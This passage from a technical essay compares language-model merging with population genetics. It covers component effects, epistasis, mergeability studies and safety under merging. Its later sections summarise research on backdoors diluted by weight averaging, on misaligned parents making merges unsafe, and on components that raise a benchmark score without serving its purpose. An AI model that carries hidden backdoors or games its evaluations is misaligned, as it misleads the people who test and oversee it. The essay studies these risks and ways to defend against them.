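The mean of these differences estimates the average effect of the component,

E(a) = Σ P(B) × [ F(B with a) − F(B without a) ]

where F is the score, the sum runs over all possible backgrounds B, and P(B) is the share of each background in the pool.

Step 3 is difficult because adding a component can change how much the other parents contribute to the child. With plain averaging, adding a fourth parent cuts each of the other three parents' shares from a third to a quarter, so the difference in score also includes the effect of that loss. The developer can avoid this by averaging four models in both cases, using the base model as the fourth when the component is left out. TIES has no equivalent fix, because a new component can change which of the other parents' changes are kept. A component's effect measured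 under TIES therefore may not hold under another merge rule.

The differences vary between backgrounds partly because of epistasis and partly because tests are finite. Suppose each test has 1,000 questions, and on 10% of them one model of the pair is right and the other wrong. Chance then gives each difference a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard deviation due to epistasis is about √(4² − 1²) = 3.9 points. With 16 backgrounds, the standard error of the mean would be 4/√16 = 1 point. Adding backgrounds would reduce this error far more than adding questions, which would barely change it.

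A developer with many components to measure can save work by including each one in each merge with probability one half. In 64 such merges, about 32 contain any given component and 32 don't, and the difference between the two groups' mean scores estimates the component's effect. The same 64 models can be used to estimate every component's effect. The estimates are noisier because the groups also differ by chance in their other components. If scores vary between merges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is about 1.25 points.

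### A component that helps only beside another

Suppose *a* teaches a model to write out long calculations and another component, *b*, teaches it to look for mistakes in written calculations. Either may do harm without the other:

| | without *b* | with *b* |
|---|---|---|
| without *a* | 50 | 48 |
| with *a* | 47 | 58 |

Adding *a* costs 3 points in a host without *b* and gains 10 in a host with it. If a share q of hosts carry *b*, the average effect of *a* is

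E(a) = 10q − 3(1 − q) = 13q − 3

The average effect is positive only if q exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. A developer whose pool has *b* in one host in ten would measure an average effect of −1.7 points, while one whose pool has it in half the hosts would measure +3.5. Both measurements would be correct. The mean alone doesn't show how widely the effect varies between hosts, so the standard deviation is also needed. At q = ½ it is 6.5 points, nearly twice the mean.

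By the same arithmetic, *b* has an average effect of 13p − 2, where p is the share of hosts with *a*, so its effect is positive only if p exceeds 2/13. Suppose merging mixes the two components freely and selection is weak. If each is in 10% of hosts, both become rarer, even though the model with both is the best of the four. If each is in 20%, the average effect is −0.4 points for *a* and +0.6 for *b*. *b* then spreads first, and *a* starts to spread once *b*'s share passes 3/13.

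A developer who finds such a pair can treat it as a single component. It adds 8 points to any host that has neither part, but combining the parts increases linkage, as it usually does.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is another way to credit a component. It was designed for dividing a team's earnings among its members. For a merge of n components, imagine adding them one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when *a* goes in. The Shapley value of *a* is the mean of that change over all orders:

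φ(a) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with a) − F(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. In the example, φ is 3.5 for *a* and 4.5 for *b*. Shapley values always add up to the merge's total gain over the base, which is 8 here.

If each other component is present independently with probability q, the Shapley value equals the average effect at q = ½ when there are two components. With more, the two measures can differ. Suppose three components add 12 points when all are present and nothing otherwise. At q = ½, the other two are both present in a quarter of hosts, so each component's average effect is 3 points. Its Shapley value is 4, because it is added last in a third of the possible orders, and the last component adds all 12 points. In general, the Shapley value is the mean of the average effect over all values of q from 0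 to 1. In this example the average effect is 12q², which has a mean of 4.

Shapley values are useful for dividing credit for one finished merge, for example among the people who supplied its parts. They are less useful for predicting which components will spread, because they don't depend on how common each partner is. The Shapley value of *a* is 3.5 whether *b* is in 90% of hosts or 10%, but at 10% *a* would be declining.

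### Mixability

The mixability that Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined for alleles is an average of the same kind. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* illustrates its role in selection with a table of fitness values, where the rows are the alleles of one gene and the columns are the alleles of another. Selection without sex favors the combination with the highest value in the table, while selection with sex favors the alleles whose rows and columns have the highest averages, weighted by how common each partner is.

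The mixability of allele i is

mᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼ Δᵢⱼ

where yⱼ is the frequency of partner allele j and Δᵢⱼ is the fitness of the combination relative to a baseline of 1, in units of the strength of selection, s. The allele's own frequency xᵢ changes each generation to

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (1 + s mᵢ) / (1 + s m̄)

with m̄ the population's mean. In the example with *a* and *b*, selection without recombination would settle on the 58-point pair. With free recombination and *b* in half the hosts, models with *a* average 52.5 points and models without it average 49. The difference is the 3.5 points by which *a* is favoured.

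The proof assumes that fitness differences are very small and that alleles of different genes combine independently. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, dropped both assumptions and showed that allele frequencies still follow an update rule of this kind. But without independence, an allele's average fitness is taken only over the partners it actually has, so hitchhiking can inflate that average. The with-and-without procedure avoids this by choosing the backgrounds independently of the component.

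An allele's mixability depends on the population it is in. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) points out that an allele that mixes well with one distribution of partners may mix badly with another, as *a* does when *b* becomes rare. But Vasylenko and colleagues found that alleles that do better across existing combinations are also the most likely to do better across the far larger number of untested ones. A sample of backgrounds is therefore a reasonable guide to other combinations from the same pool, though the developer should measure again if the pool changes.

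### Neurons bred on their average score

In the 1990s, computer scientists built an algorithm that selects parts of networks in much the same way. Ordinary evolutionary methods select whole networks and so have the linkage problem, as Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) point out in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*.

SANE, which Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) presented in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*, evolves a population of single neurons instead, each with its own connections and weights. In every generation, the algorithm assembles many networks from different groups of neurons and tests them on the task. Each neuron's fitness is the average score of the networks it belonged to. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *David E. Moriarty*, SANE then uses these averages to decide which neurons to cross.

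SANE never compares a network with and without a given neuron, but with random groups it doesn't need to. If every neuron takes part in the same share π of networks, and the networks with neuron i average Wᵢ against an overall average of W̄, then

average with i − average without i = (Wᵢ − W̄) / (1 − π)

The neuron with the highest average score therefore also has the largest average effect. This is the random design with 64 merges, repeated every generation with selection added.

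Moriarty and Miikkulainen tested SANE on the inverted pendulum, where a controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. SANE found working networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an earlier learning method, and twice as fast as Q-learning and GENITOR, which evolves whole networks. Its networks generalised just as well. Moriarty and Miikkulainen credit the method with promoting both cooperation and specialisation. Specialisation makes sense under this scoring, because a neuron that duplicates a common one adds little to most networks, while one that does a job the others don't raises the score of nearly every network it joins.

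Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to single weights. Their algorithm, CoSyNE, keeps a separate population of values for each connection and reshuffles them between networks, so a weight can land in a different network each generation. Each weight still gets the score of just one network within a generation, but reshuffling over many generations separates its contribution from that of its host. CoSyNE was more efficient than the other methods they tried on difficult versions of the pole-balancing task, some with two poles.

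Constant reshuffling in both algorithms tends to remove neurons and weights that depend on one particular partner. Merging lacks this advantage because fine-tuned components have not been reshuffled in this way. Pole-balancing networks are also tiny and quick to test, whereas each test of a merged language model may take thousands of questions.

### Merging adapters with random partners

The closest published equivalent for language models is a score that Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Will it Merge?*. They merge an adapter with a random set of other adapters, test the result on the adapter's own task, repeat this several times and take the mean:

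S(a) = mean over random partner sets of F(base + merge of a and partners)

They call this mergeability. For one experiment they took 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly in an eight-option multiple-choice test. They trained a separate adapter for each question, using text about its subject, and this corrected the answer in 639 cases. After merging, some adapters kept their fact in every trial and others in none. The distribution of scores differed clearly from what chance would produce if all adapters were equally robust.

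The mergeability score measures how well an adapter's knowledge survives merging, which is only part of its contribution. It doesn't subtract the accuracy the model would have without the adapter. This affects the main finding, that adapters merge better when the base model already knows more about the task. In a second set of 81 adapters, each at least 99% accurate on its own task, those with higher scores tended to be for tasks on which the base model was already more accurate. If the base model scores 80% on one task and 10% on another, and a merged model scores 90% and 60%, the first adapter has the higher mergeability score, but both have kept a little over half of the accuracy that fine-tuning added.

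The factual questions avoid most of this problem, since the base model got all of them wrong. But adapters scored higher when the base had come close to the right answer, and in those cases a small change from unrelated adapters might have been enough to produce it. Scoring the same partner sets without the adapter would show whether this happened.

Rahamim and colleagues also argue that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter and little on its partners. They took adapters with a perfect score, meaning they had survived every merge in the first round, and merged them with partners from low-scoring and high-scoring groups. These adapters did about equally well with every group. However, they were the adapters least likely to be sensitive to partners, and adapters that had survived half their merges would have made a harder test. Each adapter also changed only one matrix in one layer to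 store one fact, which limits how much the adapters could conflict.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their 190 pairs of vision models that a merge's success depends instead on the partner and the merge rule. They combined their 28 measures into a weighted sum and tested its predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merge rule and the model. The five most important measures were the same for averaging and DARE, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five.

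This is good evidence that the merge rule matters, but weaker evidence about partners. Every measure compares two models, so a model that is unusual in itself will look distant from all its partners. The 190 pairs are all the possible pairs of 20 models, which would allow a more direct test:

score of A with B = overall mean + g(A) + g(B) + h(A, B)

Mergeability is a property of the individual models if most of the variation is in the g terms, and of the pairing if most is in the h terms. Plant breeders make the same split when they cross many lines in all combinations, and call the two parts general and specific combining ability. If the h terms are large, a component would need testing on many backgrounds, even if disagreement between parents helps identify the riskiest ones.

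### Weight disentanglement

There is one condition under which a single background would be enough. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it weight disentanglement. Suppose a developer adds several task vectors τₜ to a base θ₀ at strengths αₜ, and no input belongs to more than one task. The model f is disentangled if its output splits into

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

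where each gₜ is zero for inputs outside task t, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of the tasks. On an input from task t, only that task's vector affects the output. Added task vectors then leave each other's tasks alone, and each has the same effect on its own task in every combination.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with the disentanglement error. For each of two tasks, they find the share of inputs on which a model with both task vectors answers differently from a model with only that task's vector, then add the two shares. In a small CLIP model, the error was low near the base model but rose when they added the vectors at more than their original strength.

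A disentangled component can still be bad, since a vector can ruin performance on its own task without affecting any other. The requirement that tasks have separate inputs also suits image collections better than chat models, where an update for politeness and an update for programming both apply to a polite request for code.

At the time, a common explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model behaves almost linearly:

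f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

The right-hand side is the model's tangent space. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation on CLIP by replacing the network with this approximation, either after fine-tuning or before it. The results for a small CLIP model with eight task vectors added were:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Share of specialists' accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4 | 76.5 |
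| Linear approximation after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Linear approximation before fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 |

The drop from 71.4% to 57.1% shows that ordinary task arithmetic relies on nonlinear parts of the network, so the common explanation was incomplete. But fine-tuning the linear version from the start gave a better merge, because its task vectors interfered less. Outputs add exactly in a linear model, but the merge in the last row still lost nearly 15% of the specialists' accuracy because each vector also changed outputs on the other tasks' inputs. Randomly initialised networks showed no disentanglement between meaningful tasks, so pretraining seems to produce it.

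Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, blended the weights of two fine-tunes of one base and found that the activity in each layer was close to the same blend of the parents' activity. This makes the internal effect of a half-strength component fairly predictable. Its effect on the score is less predictable, because half the internal change may or may not be enough to change the answer.

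### When effects add

More recent work gives a better idea of which components have stable effects. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved conditions under which a model can do two tasks after both task vectors are added. Their proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, and doesn't assume that it behaves linearly. Each task is a yes-or-no question decided by one pattern in the input, and α measures how similar the two tasks' patterns are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. A developer adds the first task vector at full strength and the second at strength λ. If α is zero or positive, both tasks succeed when λ is at least about 1 − α and not too large, but if α is negative, no value of λ works for both.

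They also tested a full-sized vision transformer on coloured digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the colours either gave the same clue in both training sets, gave opposite clues, or gave a clue in only one of them. With the best λ in each case, the results were:

| Relation between tasks | Best λ | Task 1 (change from specialist) | Task 2 (change from specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
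| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.83% (−3.06) | 88.40% (−5.65) |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.62% (0.00) | 92.46% (−3.23) |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.54% (−16.70) | 62.52% (−33.72) |

The aligned tasks merged best, but their effects were not additive. The model already scored 90.51% on the second task without the second vector, so the vector added only about 2 points in that host. Two components that provide the same ability make each other redundant, which is also epistasis. A good merge therefore does not prove that its components have separate effects. Separate effects are most likely when the tasks are unrelated.

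A component's performance alone can also be a poor guide to its performance after merging. In *No Task Vector Is an Island*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) compared specialists trained by reinforcement learning with specialists trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher gives feedback on each word or word piece. The reinforcement-learning specialists served as the teachers. On Qwen3-4B, they averaged 57.23% over five tasks and the students averaged 56.16%, but after merging with TIES, the students' task vectors scored higher, at 56.19% against 55.38% for the teachers'. The students' merges had the higher average in seven of eight comparisons across two base models and four merge rules.

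The advantages were all below one point, and each score is a mean of only three repetitions. The students' updates were also smaller, at 60% to 69% of the length of the teachers' in the two cases reported. Smaller updates interfere less with the others in a merge, so some of the advantage might disappear if both kinds had the same length. In a test on one programming task with the lengths made equal, merging a student with its own teacher still scored higher than either model alone. That supports the view that their updates contain different useful changes, but it doesn't show why the students' updates merge better across tasks.

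The same experiments show why a component needs to be scored on more than its own task: it can raise or lower scores on other tasks. When Zhou, Han and colleagues simply added the five reinforcement-learning vectors together, the programming score rose to 40.97% from the programming specialist's 37.51%, so the other four vectors evidently helped. On science questions, the sum scored 35.86%, down from the science specialist's 44.95%.

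Some of that harm can occur where the task vectors don't appear to conflict. In *PACT*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for task A but that fine-tuning on A barely changed, because the base model's values were already right. Another task's update can overwrite these weights, and comparing the two task vectors doesn't reveal the conflict because A's vector is close to zero there. Shi and colleagues took the 30% of weights that A's fine-tuning had changed least, kept the 30% of those to which A's loss was most sensitive, and then kept only those that task B's training had changed unusually strongly, which left less than 2% of the model.

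In a model specialised for recognising cars, resetting these weights to their base values barely changed accuracy, which went from 86.49% to 86.61%. Setting them to their base values plus 30 times the changes from a scene-recognition task cut accuracy to 5.04%. The same change reduced accuracy only to 77.93% when applied to an equal number of less sensitive weights, and to 70.64% when applied to an equal number of randomly chosen ones.

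A normal merge uses a factor far below 30 and does less damage. Adding the full car and scene vectors to the base gave 78.62% accuracy on cars, and restoring the selected weights raised this to 79.36%, recovering about a tenth of what the merge had lost. When traffic signs were merged with handwritten digits, restoring the selected weights raised accuracy from 91.55% to 93.47%, recovering nearly a quarter of the loss. Part of the recovery may come from removing some of the other task's update. Even so, a developer who checks only whether two task vectors overlap can miss this damage, whereas comparing task A's score with and without B's update includes it.

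## Components that spread without contributing

A developer who has measured average effects might expect components with no benefit to disappear over successive merges. They can persist in four ways, each with its own sign:

| How the component persists | Sign |
|---|---|
| It sits beside a useful component in a block that the merge never divides | Models with it score higher, but the advantage vanishes once a merge separates the two |
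| The merge rule favours it | It reaches most children even when nobody scores them, and a different rule changes how often it does |
| Every parent has it | Every recipe produces a child with it, so there is no model without it to compare |
| It raises the score without serving the purpose behind the score | Its average effect is positive, but a different test of the same purpose shows no gain |

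Finer recombination helps only against hitchhiking, where a component spreads because it is in the same network as good ones. It can speed the spread of a component that exploits the score, because that spread no longer depends on the quality of the rest of its network.

### Hitchhiking and undivided blocks

A hitchhiker, a component that spreads without contributing, persists as long as merges move it together with its useful neighbour. Even the random cuts that Abrantes and colleagues use rarely separate close neighbours. If every position is equally likely, a cut falls between two components with probability d/L, where d is their distance apart in the array of weights and L is its length. Two components in the same layer of a 32-layer model are at most about 1/32 of the array apart, so no more than about 3% of cuts separate them.

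Traits that nobody scores can therefore survive a long search. Abrantes and colleagues found an example when they used M2N2 to merge four image generators with the Stable Diffusion XL architecture. One, JSDXL, had learned from Japanese prompts and the other three mainly from English ones. They merged only the U-Nets, the networks that turn random noise into a picture, and kept JSDXL's tokeniser and text encoder, which convert the prompt into numbers. They merged the attention layers separately from the rest, much as chromosomes recombine separately.

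Abrantes and colleagues scored each model by giving it Japanese captions of 2,000 photographs and measuring how closely its pictures resembled the originals. On test photographs, the merged model scored 84.85%, compared with 83.97% for JSDXL and at most 75.80% for the others. The merged model also followed English prompts, even though no English captions had counted towards selection.

To measure this, they gave each model 100 Japanese captions and their English translations, then compared the two pictures from each pair of captions. The average similarity was 0.787 for the merged model, 0.701 for JSDXL and between 0.567 and 0.584 for the other three. This measures consistency between languages, which is not quite the same as skill in English. A model that drew every scene in the same photographic style would score somewhat higher without understanding either caption any better. But the example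 pictures suggest that the merged model understood both captions.

### Whether English ability hitchhiked

One explanation is hitchhiking. Parts of the English-trained U-Nets that improved the pictures may have carried along neighbouring parts that handle English. The other is shared circuitry, where the same weights turn a description into a picture whatever language it is in. Selection on Japanese captions would then preserve those weights because they help with Japanese, and English ability would survive as a side effect.

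Shared circuitry seems more likely. Every English prompt passed through JSDXL's text encoder, which the search never changed, so some of the ability to read English must have come from there. The other parents' U-Nets had learned to work with the output of a different encoder, so anything specific to English in them would have received unfamiliar input. But the experiment can't settle the question, because it has no unselected merge as a control. If random merges of the same four parents kept English equally well, selection on Japanese captions would have contributed little to preserving it.

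A more direct test would replace the merged model's blocks with JSDXL's versions, one at a time, and score both languages after each change. If English ability hitchhiked, some replacements should harm English and leave Japanese unchanged. If the two languages share circuitry, both scores should mostly fall together.

The difference affects whether a developer can remove an unwanted trait. Dividing the block more finely can remove a hitchhiker, but it can't separate a harmful trait from a useful one if both depend on the same weights.

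### Meiotic drive and the t haplotype

In biology, an allele can also spread by distorting inheritance. In meiotic drive, it gets into more than half of a carrier's sperm or eggs, rather than the half expected under fair meiosis.

The t haplotype, a long stretch of chromosome in mice, is a well-known example. Parts of it are inverted, which prevents crossovers with the normal chromosome and keeps its genes together. In a male with one copy, it produces something like a poison that disables sperm, along with an antidote that protects the sperm carrying the haplotype. Such males often pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, although males with two copies are sterile.

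Suppose males with one copy pass the haplotype to a share k of their offspring, females pass it to half of theirs, and carriers of either sex have a fraction c fewer offspring than other mice. While the haplotype is rare, its frequency is multiplied each generation by

(1 − c)(k + ½)

With k = 0.9, the haplotype spreads as long as c is below about 29%. Under fair meiosis, k is ½ and any c above zero makes it decline. The haplotype also needs the poison and the antidote to stay linked, because a crossover that separated them would leave sperm that their own chromosome's product could disable.

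Merge rules can be biased in a similar way. TIES keeps large changes and gives them more weight in choosing a sign, so a change may reach the child because of its size, even if it isn't useful. This bias acts before anyone scores the child and recurs at every merge, so it could spread a slightly harmful change, as drive does.

The comparison fails because the two biases arise differently. Natural selection refined the t haplotype's poison and antidote because they increased its transmission. In ordinary training, gradient descent determines an update's size as it reduces a loss, and whether the update would survive a merge has no effect on that size. A merge rule is therefore more likely to favour components by accident than to favour ones adapted to exploit its bias. Larger changes also tend to matter more for the task, so the bias will often favour useful components.

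Majority rules also differ from drive in that they work against changes that only a few parents have, whereas the t haplotype can spread from a single carrier. A majority vote can help a useless change stay common, but it does little to make a rare one common.

The origin of the bias could change if developers kept merging models that came from earlier merges. Abrantes and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that models evolving together face strong pressure to remain compatible, because one that no longer merges well leaves no viable offspring. Compatibility isn't harmful in itself, but this pressure would select for getting through merges, which ordinary training doesn't do.

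### A large update against a small one

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested what happens when one parent's update is much larger than the other's. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters in two ways. One version learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other learned to refuse harmful prompts. The refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer. They then merged the two versions with equal weights under four rules:

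| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived the merge, while grading almost disappeared. Where the two updates had opposite signs, the refusal update determined the sign 73.5% of the time. Nobody scored the merged models to choose between the behaviours, so any advantage refusal had came from the parents and the merge rule.

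Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difference in size between the two updates, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Averaging halves both updates regardless of their size, yet it also lost most of the grading ability. The team then retrained the refusal specialist on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the grading specialist, which made large changes about 40 times rarer. Grading still scored at most 10.5% under averaging, spherical interpolation and TIES. Only DARE with TIES shifted towards grading, with 20.0% correct grades and 29.2% refusals.

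Part of the problem may be that the behaviours compete, since a model that refuses a harmful prompt has not graded it. Guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, and most of the merges scored well below that, so the merged models may often have refused to grade at all. That would make the problem partly a conflict of conventions. Choudhary and colleagues propose merging the original specialists after scaling their updates to the same length, which would better test the effect of update size.

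### What every parent has

If all the parents have the same version of a component, recombination can't remove it. Task arithmetic, for example, keeps the base at full strength however much it scales the parents' updates. A flaw in the base reaches every child intact unless some parent's training happened to change it. The flaw's average effect can't be measured from the merges either, because every merge contains it.

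*Fuse to Forget* (2023) averaged models that had learned shortcuts, which are misleading cues that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. When the parent models had learned different shortcuts, averaging largely removed them while preserving the task that all the parents could do. A shortcut that the parents shared survived, only slightly weakened. Averaging preserved both the task and the shared shortcut because the parents had them in common, even though only the task was useful.

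A shared flaw can look like damage from merging. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged new skills into safety-trained base models and found that the merged models' weaknesses were often already present in the base. The effect of adding a harmless skill also depended on the base, and bases with weak safety training lost more of that training. A developer who tests only the merged model would blame the merge or the new skill. Testing the base in the same way avoids this mistake, but removing the flaw requires further training or a different version from outside the pool.

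*Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which evolves combinations of expert models with harmlessness as one of its objectives, acknowledges that the method is limited by how safe the experts are. The method can find better compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, but even a longer search can't add safe behaviour that none of the experts has.

### Raising the score without serving its purpose

A component that exploits the score is the hardest to detect with the methods described so far, because its average effect on the score is positive. Testing it on more backgrounds only makes the estimate of that effect more precise.

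In the refusal experiment, for example, a search that scored only the share of harmful prompts refused would choose DARE with TIES, at 85.3%. But that model also refused 27.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for the base. The score is meant to prevent harm while keeping the model useful, and a component that made the model refuse nearly everything would raise the score without serving that purpose.

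Ma, Shi and colleagues found a less obvious gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. Developers usually test safety by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting refusals. Some merged models did well on such a list but were much easier to manipulate than others with similar scores. Adding a maths skill also appeared to make two of the base models safer, but most of the improvement came from how the test judged copyright requests, so the score overstated the maths update's effect on safety.

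The remedy is to keep at least one test with the same purpose out of selection. For safety, the tests would include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and attempts to get around refusals as well as direct requests. A component that improves results only on the test used for selection is suspect, though the other tests may be too noisy to show a small gain.

### Early findings on safety training

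Safety training, for example, often matters greatly to the developer but contributes little to a maths or coding score, so it is an unscored trait in a search that measures only those skills.

Work from 2024 showed that merging could weaken both safety training and hidden harmful behaviour. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hammoud and colleagues found a single misaligned parent could make a merged model unsafe while leaving its task scores largely unchanged. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging could dilute a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The team averaged one clean model with five small language models that each had a different backdoor. On a test of judging film reviews, the triggers'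 average success rate fell from 95.0% to 23.1%. The clean model gave the same wrong answers 18.4% of the time through ordinary error, so little of the backdoors' effect remained.

These findings can be explained by how many parents had each trait. Each backdoor was in only one of six parents, so averaging kept a sixth of the update behind it. Safety training is also in a minority when a developer merges one safety-trained chat model with several specialists that lack it. Averaging weakens any component that few parents have, so it can dilute safety training as well as backdoors.

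*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives newer evidence of dilution. It merged two instruction-tuned models with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output worsened and settled near the base's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper concludes that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base. The measurements are consistent with that for these two models, but averaging two models' weights doesn't guarantee behaviour that falls between theirs. For merges more generally, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that parts that are harmless in each parent can combine to produce unsafe behaviour.

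### Methods that protect safety

One response is to choose weights by their measured importance instead of by the size of their changes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, blame part of the loss of safety on selection by size. Their method gives each weight an importance score,

I = E |θ ⊙ ∇L|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It keeps a parent's change only where the weight is important in both the base and that parent, and it drops positions that more than one parent claims. For a merge of a chat model and a coding model with 8 billion parameters each, the results were:

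| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Coding test passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.50 | 3.65 |
| Coding parent | 61.25 | 42.68 |
| Task arithmetic | 38.00 | 18.90 |
| TIES | 45.00 | 33.53 |
| Model Stock | 17.25 | 39.02 |
| LED-Merging | 14.75 | 37.80 |

Task arithmetic and TIES produced merges about midway between the parents on harmful requests, as one would expect from dilution. LED-Merging was much safer and lost little coding ability. Model Stock, an existing merge method, came close on safety and was slightly better at coding, so measuring importance isn't the only way to get this result. But when the chat model was merged with a maths model, LED-Merging answered only 49.89% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 55.37% for TIES.

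The merged model answered fewer harmful requests than either parent, which is surprising if a merged model can be no safer than its safer parent. The merge may have removed changes that interfered with the chat model's safety training, or it may have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general. Testing it on harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) provides a real counterpart to *a* and *x*. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school maths raised its accuracy from 73.80% to 78.24%, but also raised the share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%. Someone selecting on maths alone would choose the fine-tuned model and get the increase in harmful answers too.

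SafeMERGE compares the direction of each layer's update with directions associated with safety training. If the two differ too much, it blends the layer with the same layer from a model fine-tuned on safety examples. Harmful answers fell to 8.8% and maths accuracy rose slightly, to 78.50%. When Djuhera and colleagues chose which layers to blend by distance instead of direction, harmful answers fell only to 17.4% and accuracy dropped to 42.1%.

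This suggests that most of the safety damage was a hitchhiker, not an unavoidable part of learning maths. But SafeMERGE also adds new safety training, which may be why its model was safer than the original. SafeLoRA, an earlier method in the same comparison, is a cleaner test because it changes the maths update without adding layers from a safety specialist. It reduced harmful answers to 15.1% and left maths accuracy at 77.90%, removing over three quarters of the safety damage and less than a tenth of the maths gain.

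Roy and colleagues build protection into the merge itself. Their method, AlignMerge, looks for a displacement δ from an instruction-tuned base that minimises

L_geo(δ) + λ_align ‖P_A δ‖² + λ_bud [max(0, A_min − A)]²

The first term keeps the child close to its parents. The second penalises movement along the directions, picked out by P_A, to which safety behaviour is most sensitive. The third applies only when an alignment score A falls below a chosen minimum. On Llama-3 8B, the share of toxic outputs was 22.7% with averaging, 17.6% with TIES, 11.8% with SafeMERGE and 8.3% with AlignMerge, against 6.1% for the safety-trained parent. AlignMerge's share rose to 14.7% without the second term and 13.9% without the third, so both seem to matter.

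The score A measures how clearly the model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Roy and colleagues list relying on it as a limitation, since a merged model could separate the prompts more clearly without behaving more safely. The toxicity results are more convincing because they come from measuring the model's outputs.

Like meiotic drive, these methods bias transmission, here towards components that the developer wants to keep whatever they contribute to the task score. That makes sense when the score leaves out something important, but the methods protect safety components only as well as the developer can identify them. Ma, Shi and colleagues propose a similar filter that, before the merge, removes the part of an update that overlaps with safety-related directions. They found that it could undo one kind of safety damage with little loss of skill, but it didn't repair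 weaknesses already in the base model or damage outside those directions.

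## Merging over many generations

A single merge can separate *a* from *x*, but *a* becomes common only over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose again that each extra point multiplies a component's odds by e^0.1 per round. A component worth 4 points that starts in one model in a thousand takes about 17 rounds to reach half of the models. It spreads according to its average effect only if it is repeatedly combined with new partners and the better offspring become the next parents.

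Without new models to merge with, the linkage problem comes back. If people only fine-tune the 54-point model, which has *a* without *x*, whatever they add is linked to *a*. A new flaw that lowers the score by 5 points would put the model below the base model, and developers would discard it, including *a*.

The component also doesn't spread if nobody builds on the offspring. Developers could merge the same two parents a hundred times and find the 54-point model each time, but *a* would not become more common among the models they start from.

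### A model with and without sex

How often a component has to meet new partners depends on how strongly components interact. Neher and Shraiman (2009), in *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, worked this out for genes in a population that reproduces partly with sex and partly without. They split the fitness of a genotype into two parts:

F = A + E

A is the sum of the alleles' separate effects, and E is the epistatic part. In the simpler of the two versions, each genotype has a fixed E drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A child that mixes two different parents gets roughly the mean of their A values but a new E, while an exact copy keeps its parent's A and E.

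A new generation arises as follows:

1. Each individual puts copies of its genotype into a common pool. The expected number is e^(F − F̄), where F̄ is the population's mean fitness.
2. With probability r, a new individual outcrosses, which means that it has two parents from the pool and takes each allele at random from one or the other.
3. Otherwise, the new individual is an exact copy of one genotype from the pool.

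### Why there is a critical rate

A rare genotype might leave e^0.2 offspring on average, about 22% more than a typical one. Only a share 1 − r of new individuals are exact copies of a parent, so the genotype's frequency changes by a factor of about (1 − r)e^0.2 each generation. At r = 0.1 the factor is 1.10, and the genotype grows into a clone, a group of identical individuals. At r = 0.4 the factor is 0.73, and outcrossing breaks up the genotype faster than selection can multiply it. Recombination breaks up a clone less often once it is common, because many of its matings are between identical individuals and change nothing.

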